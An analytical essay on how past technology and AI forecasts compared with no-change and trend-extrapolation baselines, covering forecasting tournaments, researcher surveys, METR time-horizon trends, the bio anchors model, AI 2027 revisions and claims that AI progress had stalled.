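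### Predictions written down in advance

Old lists of predictions avoid part of this problem, because the failures stay on the list. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts judged about 45 percent of these forecasts to be accurate. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

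Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the predictions on the list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this as a sign of extreme overconfidence, but notes that many of the forecasts were vague and that nobody recorded what other experts expected at the time.

Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, and no other field did better than 50 percent. Albright advised looking for sustained trends in the underlying technology, such as the falling cost of computer chips. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay argued that someone who in 1966 had extended the recent pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and daily life would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Kay gave an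 overall impression and did not measure the trends, but his account suggests that the trend default can fail across most of an economy at once.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked predictions from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. She counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the predicted time span, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 could be off by up to three years and still count. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

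| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 16% |
| Random guess (calculated) | – | 21% |

Trend analysis did best, but its lead depends on one NASA document, *Outlook for Space*, which supplied half of the successful quantitative forecasts. Without it, the success rate falls to 37 percent, about the same as for models. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND report, so the experts' 16 percent success rate may reflect that report more than experts in general. Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, but her test could only detect methods that did worse than guessing, and the experts' success rate was below the rate expected from guessing.

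*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of technology forecasts alone, also found quantitative methods the most accurate. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at judging whether something will happen and quantitative methods at judging when. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than those about other technologies, though the data didn't explain why. Predicted events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later.

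Only one of these retrospectives directly compares predictions of change with predictions of no change. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions Americans made in that period about future technology and its effects. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of no change were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, and specialists did no better in their own fields than anyone else.

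## How have forecasts of AI compared with the two defaults?

Forecasts about AI have a shorter record than forecasts about airplanes or solar panels, but the people who collected them have often checked them more carefully. Since 2016, researchers and forecasting groups have asked thousands of people for dates and probabilities, and later compared many of the answers with events. We can therefore compare the forecasts of people who thought hard about AI with those of someone who simply assumed no change or extended the trend.

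### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organizers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants last revised their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

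By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. For four AI achievements, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
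| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than the participants had expected in all four cases, so the errors were not random scatter around a good central guess.

A cautious reading is that the results favor the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4, the range of the ratios for single outcomes. For example, the experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but this treats the four surprises as independent, and rapid progress in language models was behind all of them.

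The same people expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. These machines were already capturing roughly 0.01 million tonnes a year when the tournament took place, so a no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right.

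Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

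These scores cover all the subjects, and the Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, such as those involving nuclear weapons, or about slow-moving quantities whose trends persisted. A no-change forecast does well on such questions but would have been badly wrong about AI benchmarks, whose scores rose steeply. So although the tournament is good evidence that simple rules are hard to beat, it doesn't help much in choosing which rule to use for AI.

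Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. The resolved questions have not settled the disagreement, because the Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on them and their beliefs about long-run risks.

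### Contests on benchmark scores

Forecasters in an earlier contest also underestimated progress. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters in mid-2021 to predict progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The best score on MATH was then about 7 percent. The forecasters expected about 13 percent a year later, but the best score reached about 50 percent, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU they expected about 57 percent, and the best model reached about 68 percent.

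The forecasters predicted too little change, but a no-change forecast would have been even less accurate. In Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters underestimated progress again, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

Open Philanthropy published one analyst's review of an AI forecasting tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus. He found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

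Metaculus forecasts have also been compared with Laplace's rule, the formula from the sunrise problem. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts scored better than Laplace's rule by 0.88 on the AI questions and by 1.25 on all questions. He cautions that the smaller improvement on AI may only mean that the site asks harder questions about it.

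A larger group did well at forecasting AI progress in 2025. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people through its newsletter and on X, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The second column of the table is also the no-change forecast.

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
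| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
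| Americans who name computers or technological advances as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was more accurate than a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks and on revenue. The margin is smaller if the comparison starts from the scores of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had already reached 71.7 percent, so a no-change forecast would have missed by 9 points, while the median forecast missed by 7. On FrontierMath, o3 scored 24 percent, and the median forecast was still far more accurate than no change.

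Public concern went the other way. It barely moved, and the no-change forecast was about eight times as close as the median.

Forecasters who underestimated progress on Cybench often argued that the tasks looked hard instead of extending the existing trend. Extending the trend sometimes gave forecasts that were too low as well. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in the year, but it grew almost fivefold from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion.

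Most of these forecasters already expected rapid progress. Half of them thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist by 2030. Those who expected such machines later did equally well on the survey, which suggests that accuracy in forecasting benchmarks a year ahead did not depend on when forecasters expected such machines to arrive.

### What AI researchers expected

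In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and counted six predictions that were too early and six that were too late. The researchers had correctly predicted that AI would write a passable history essay in 2023.

Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, only 45 of whom had taken part before. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than the median prediction and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90 percent confidence intervals. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had predicted were four to ten years away. The researchers also gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. An AI program had beaten a World Series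 of Poker champion in 2019, but the median prediction for that milestone was 2027.

The second group knew six more years of AI history than the first but did much worse. Alexander suggests that the researchers may have been picking a number of years that sounded reasonable more than forecasting a date. The writer Charles Platt noticed that predictions of advanced AI tend to stay the same number of years away as time passes. If researchers think "about six years" sounds right for a moderately hard problem, they will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then solves the problem in 2023, the first group is off by one year and the second by five, although both used the same rule.

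The data partly fit this account. Over the six years, the median predicted date moved three years later, halfway between staying fixed and moving back a year every year.

The wording of the questions also affected the answers more than it should have. In 2016, researchers were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and their median answer was 2061. When the question was when machines could fully automate every occupation, which amounts to the same thing, the median was 2138. A 77-year difference between the two wordings suggests that the researchers did not have a settled model of AI progress.

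The largest changes in researchers' forecasts between the two surveys brought dates forward. Researchers moved the date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, from 2051 to 2027, and the date for proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals from 2066 to 2037. AI systems have since reached both levels. For the next survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after ChatGPT's success. The median date for machines that outperform workers at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before.

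### An expert panel and METR's trend line

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons from a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The forecasts were for horizons at an 80 percent success rate, which are much shorter than the usual 50 percent ones. The longest 80 percent horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours.

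For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. METR's original long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, gives nearly the same answer. Starting from 1.5 hours with about 8.4 months left in the year, it reaches 3.4 hours. The four-month doubling time that some analysts preferred by then would have given about 6.4 hours.

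The panel was much more cautious about later years. If the 80 percent horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Together, the experts' two answers imply a heavily damped trend, with the doubling time lengthening from seven months to between two and a half and three years from 2027 onward.

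On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated the 80 percent horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. At the seven-month pace, the horizon would not have reached that length until late November.

A single result like this deserves some caution because METR's measurements had become imprecise by the spring, as Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could solve some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its horizon. METR's confidence interval for that horizon, at a 50 percent success rate, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

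In November 2026, using a new set of harder tasks, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models at a 50 percent success rate. The horizon at 80 percent success was four to six times shorter in METR's original study and eight times shorter in April 2026, when the leading figures were 12 hours at 50 percent and 1.5 hours at 80 percent. Those ratios would put the 80 percent horizon in November between 3.4 and 6.8 hours. On that estimate, the panel's forecast for the end of the year was either about right or up to 50 percent too low. The slowdown the panel expects has yet to be tested.

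In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted that the 50 percent time horizon would double about every 170 days over the next two years. He was writing in August 2025, when GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours.

| Forecast made in August 2025 | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 3 hours |
| METR's original trend (207-day doubling time) | about 14 hours |
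| Greenblatt (170-day doubling time) | about 20 hours |
| Longest measured among public models | 27 hours |

The change of task set makes the last figure only roughly comparable with the others, but no plausible correction would rescue the no-change forecast.

The panel has also had trouble with wording, as Grace did. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), an early report from the panel gave a 23 percent probability to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, but the Institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario. It corrected the text after critics objected. In its 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the Institute again asked when most panelists will agree that it exists. The experts put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80 percent and, if it comes, expect it in 2050. These are therefore partly forecasts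 of other experts' opinions.

### Where forecasters expected too much

The most famous overestimates come from the first two decades of AI research. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the field's founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In a 2016 review of early AI forecasts, Muehlhauser placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, though he thought later writers had exaggerated how much hype there was.

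Simon had examples of programs that proved theorems in logic and played checkers, but he had no series of measurements to extend. He generalized from a few successes on small problems to all human work. Over the next 20 years, a forecast that machines would remain unable to do most human jobs was much more accurate than his.

Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In *A Bet*, Lee (2010) records a $500 wager with his friend Ryan Avent, who thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. Avent would win if, on her sixteenth birthday in 2026, a person with no license could get into a commercially available car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. The trip had to be legal, and nobody could help steer the car, even remotely.

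Lee expected to win for several reasons. The 2010 prototypes relied on a person behind the wheel to take over in tricky situations. A product for the public needs far more work than one that trained staff operate in a laboratory, especially when a fault can kill someone. Lee expected manufacturers to face larger lawsuits than individual drivers do, and regulators to get more blame for approving a car that killed someone than for delaying one that would have saved lives. He also thought the legal debate would not start in earnest until the technology was nearly ready, so the legal delays would come after the technical ones.

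Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026, as Avent had been too optimistic about an intercity trip. But Lee was too pessimistic about taxis within cities. He had written that he doubted self-driving cars would be available to consumers before the 2030s, but Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had expanded to several other American cities by the time the bet came due.

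*The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* announces another bet, with an even stricter test. The programmer John Carmack bet Jeff Atwood, who writes the blog Coding Horror, $10,000 that by January 1, 2030, passengers in major cities will be able to use commercial cars that drive themselves under all conditions.

These overestimates concern broad achievements that depend on many separate advances and, for cars, on laws too, while the underestimates mostly concern test scores. The 2022 tournament and the Metaculus review show the same pattern, although forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, by almost half. A forecaster can reasonably extend a benchmark trend in full while allowing more time for a product that has to work everywhere.

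### Why the "biological anchors" model was too slow

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, based on trends in AI's inputs. She estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it would take to train such a system, using "biological anchors" such as the computing capacity of a human brain or the total computation performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history. She then projected when that much computation would become affordable. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

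In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her assumption about algorithmic progress. Developers increase effective computation by buying more computing power and by finding algorithms that use it more efficiently. Cotra's forecast of spending and chip prices was close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year. Epoch AI later estimated the real rate at about 200 percent. Overall, effective computation grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had expected.

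Cotra based her figure mainly on a single study, which measured how much less computation newer image-recognition systems needed to match one from 2012. The requirement had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68 percent a year. She thought progress toward a whole transformative system would be slower than progress on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to beat, so she lowered the rate. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this figure than on any other main part of the model.

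A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. The time needed is

years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

At 3.6-fold growth a year this takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold about 12. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress reduces the 22 years to 13. Cotra's full model gave a date later than 2042 because it let growth slow down over time. The analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030.

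A commenter on the post suggested instead that social pressure may have fixed the conclusion in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The commenter noted that Cotra changed about five parts of the model when she moved her date to 2040 in 2022, so the model had room for adjustment. Alexander replied that the study she used was the only one of its kind when she wrote, that almost everything else in the model held up, and that rounding the study's figure up instead of down would still have produced a date far too late. His reply accounts well for the number, but she might still have checked it more carefully if it had led to a more startling result.

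The model's forecast was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, had pointed out that the model treated key rates as single values instead of ranges that could change over time.

Transformative AI has not arrived, so we can't yet know whether 2053 was the wrong date. Alexander judges it against current expectations, which could also be wrong. He shows more firmly that the inputs grew much faster than Cotra assumed, and that her underestimate came from a deliberately cautious adjustment to a measured trend. Extending the measured 68 percent unchanged would also have underestimated growth, but by less.

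### Dates that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might progress through 2027, ending in superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its figures for 2025 and estimated that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was much closer than a no-change forecast, which corresponds to a pace of zero.

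Progress relative to the predictions varied by measure. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, against a predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasters' central model but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, because of an error in that curve.

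By January 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved its expected dates later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented this as a move from 2027 to the early 2030s for AI that can code autonomously. It also quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, saying that the group's dates had been later than 2027 from the start and "now they are a bit longer still". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that press reports of the change contained substantial errors.

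Within three months the forecast dates were getting earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new medians for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. By November, the group was concentrating on a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". A company would rather rely on this AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

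| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the start of 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April revision came mostly from faster estimates of the trend. New models had continued the fast growth of time horizons that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change rests on judgment, and it matters as much to his forecast as the trend does. Cutting the required horizon to a third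 removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at his new pace.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute the November revision mainly to METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They calculated that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, in even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

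Some of the new dates don't assume that progress will accelerate further. If progress continues in a straight line at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher would arrive in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Extrapolating the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI increases their output gives mid-2028. Among the runs of the group's full model that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median date was February 2027. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

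The Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed its forecasts less sharply. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, while three-quarters of all participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

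Careful forecasters should revise in both directions, because someone who always moves dates earlier, or always later, could improve by making the next revision in advance. By that standard, the benchmark forecasters of 2021 to 2023 should have corrected sooner than they did. The AI Futures Project has not consistently revised in one direction, but the size of its revisions is a problem. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved by about a year and a half in three months, and the November revision depends heavily on a single estimate, which METR thought could reasonably be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

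## What became of the claims that AI progress had stalled?

A claim that AI progress has stalled is also a forecast that the next few models will be much like the current ones. Four such claims drew wide attention between 2022 and 2025, and each is now old enough to compare with the models that followed it.

### Marcus and the wall, March 2022

On March 10, 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning means training large neural networks on large amounts of data. The leading companies were improving their language models mainly by making them bigger. Marcus cited findings by researchers at two of these companies, Google and DeepMind, that bigger models wrote more fluently but gained much less in truthfulness and common sense. He also pointed out that the "scaling laws", which relate a model's size to its accuracy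 in predicting text, were only observed regularities and might stop holding.

He wrote that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, but he gave no date and did not say that AI would stop improving. He also predicted that AI would become trustworthy only when developers combined neural networks with symbol manipulation, which uses the explicit rules and variables of ordinary computer programs.

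Language models improved quickly over the next year. METR originally estimated that GPT-3.5, the leading model in its data in March 2022, had a time horizon of 36 seconds. GPT-4, released a year later, had a horizon of about four minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The horizon grew nearly sevenfold in twelve months, whereas it would have grown 3.3-fold at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months.

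Marcus's point about symbols has held up better. Current AI agents write and run ordinary programs, and in July 2025 he argued that the success of models using such tools had vindicated him. Whether he was right depends on whether a neural network that calls a program counts as the combination he had in mind. His complaint about reliability has also held up, since horizons at an 80 percent success rate are still several times shorter than those at 50 percent.

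### Weak returns to scaling, November 2024

On November 9, 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees thought Orion was no better at certain tasks, including coding. Bloomberg soon reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X that "there is no wall".

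The reporters described smaller gains from one method and wrote that the companies were turning to another, having models reason at length before answering. Marcus took the news as confirmation that language models in general had reached diminishing returns.

The reports were right about Orion. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, an expensive model with modest gains, and withdrew it from its developer service within months. But the broader claim that AI progress had stalled was already proving wrong. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and METR measured its time horizon at 22 minutes. Seven months later, o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half. That is two doublings in a period that would bring only one at the long-run rate.

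### The reception of GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after promoting it as comparable to a PhD-level expert. Many users found it only slightly better than o3, and some asked for an older model back. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and repeated that scaling alone would not produce AI with general human abilities. In the New Yorker article *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that AI tools would improve steadily but gradually over the next few years if the moderate critics he had interviewed were right.

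METR's measurements did not suggest a stall. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, listed METR's time horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon grew by 0.57 of a doubling in the 113 days between o3 and GPT-5, which implies a doubling time of 197 days, compared with METR's long-run estimate of 207 days.

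GPT-5 was therefore an ordinary step on the trend. People noticed how small the step was because they compared GPT-5 with o3, which was less than four months old. GPT-5's horizon was 34 times as long as that of GPT-4, which was 29 months old. The horizon had grown about 27-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a jump most people remembered as spectacular.

Small gains in accuracy can also greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites a study of this effect by Sinha and colleagues. If a model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, independently of the other steps, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5 percent, it has an even chance of finishing 138, twice as many, though a user who asks short questions would barely notice the difference.

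One commenter replying to tdo made a narrower claim. The curve published with the *AI 2027* scenario had the horizon at an 80 percent success rate reaching four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and the commenter could not see how any model would close that gap within the year. None did, and in April 2026 the longest 80 percent horizon was still an hour and a half. Progress had not stalled, but it was slower than that curve predicted.

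### Near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-2, 2025

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which one hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, published the test in March 2025, shortly after an early version of o3 scored 76 percent on the original ARC-AGI. In trials of the new test, at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, while language models without reasoning scored zero.

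The Foundation argued that scaling up existing systems would not be enough to solve the test and that AI needed new ideas. It didn't say how long this would take, and it offered prize money for solutions. Other people went further and treated the scores as evidence that language models could only repeat patterns from their training data. The best verified scores then rose as follows.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
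|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 16% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | 85% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

All five are reasoning models. Developers were already building such models when the test appeared, so they seem to have solved it largely by improving a known approach. The Foundation could reply that the improvements included the new ideas it had asked for.

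The argument from low scores failed because a score near zero is weak evidence of how far away success is. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), each benchmark score is a sigmoid function of capability. A gain in capability that raises the score by tens of points in the middle of the curve raises it by only a point or two near the bottom, so a test that almost every model fails can't show whether the models are improving.

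The Foundation released a third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Humans could solve all of its puzzles, but the leading AI models scored below 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra had also reached 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

### A sigmoid through fifteen models

None of these four claims specified how high AI capability would go or when it would level off. Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania specified both in a paper dated February 9, 2026. They chose METR's chart, the one that mattered most to the debate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer calling METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter greatly.

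METR had considered a sigmoid and rejected it, reporting that the inflection point would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues took METR's horizons for the 15 models that had led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

h(d) = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets how fast the curve climbs and δ₂ shifts it earlier or later. The inflection point is the date on which the bracket equals zero. They chose the values of γ, δ₁ and δ₂ that minimized the average squared gap between the curve and METR's horizons. This put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, which had already passed.

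The sigmoid fitted closely, with an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons were in minutes, as the size of these numbers implies, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. Ge and colleagues concluded that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

They wrote that they offered the curve to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, not "to establish a rigorous forecast of our own." They also called continued exponential improvement plausible, and pointed out that they had fitted and tested every curve on the same data.

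### Why the fit misled

The method gave nearly all the weight to the newest models. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of eight minutes instead of four is off by a full doubling, but that adds only 16 to the sum of squared errors. A 10 percent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 162 minutes adds more than 260.

The oldest models had almost no effect on the sigmoid fit. METR put the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 at 2, 9 and 36 seconds. A curve that gave all three a horizon of zero would add less than 0.4 to the fitted sigmoid's total squared error of about 410 (in minutes squared). Yet the steady doublings from seconds to minutes are much of the evidence for an exponential. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold error counts the same in 2019 as in 2025.

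A logarithmic scale also suits METR's estimates because their uncertainty, in minutes, grows as the time horizons get longer. The 95 percent range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, far wider than for any early model. Least squares on raw hours treats every measurement as equally precise, so this fit relied most on the least certain ones.

The ceiling causes a separate problem. Long before the inflection point, the sigmoid formula is almost the same as

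h(d) ≈ γ × e^(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Doubling γ and subtracting 0.69 from δ₂ leaves this expression unchanged, so early data can determine only a combination of the two, not the ceiling γ. Even at its inflection point, the sigmoid is only 50 percent below the exponential, or one doubling. METR's range for a single model can be wider than that, so the curve can pass its inflection point before anyone can be confident that it has bent.

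Ge and colleagues do not highlight the ceiling, but their inflection date of June 6, 2025, implies one. The two models released closest to that date were o3 and Grok 4, with horizons of 92 and 110 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, so this one must level off at between three and four hours.

METR had already measured a model above that level. It added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of nearly five hours, on December 19, 2025, according to the update log on its page of running measurements. Ge and colleagues' data ended one month before that date, and their paper appeared seven weeks after it.

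### Why a product of sigmoids can look exponential

Ge and colleagues offered a second model that doesn't depend on this ceiling. It says that two technologies drive AI capability. The base model comes from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and reasoning comes from the later training that began with o1. The two multiply:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow a sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted inflection point for base models was November 21, 2024, the same month as the reports about Orion, and the inflection point for reasoning was June 6, 2026.

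They also proved a theorem about a simplified version. Take k sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, with α at least 2, and multiply them together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × ... × σ(x − kα)

f grows exponentially until the first inflection point, then at a gradually falling rate until the last one. After that, it stays between 1/4 and 1, so it has levelled off.

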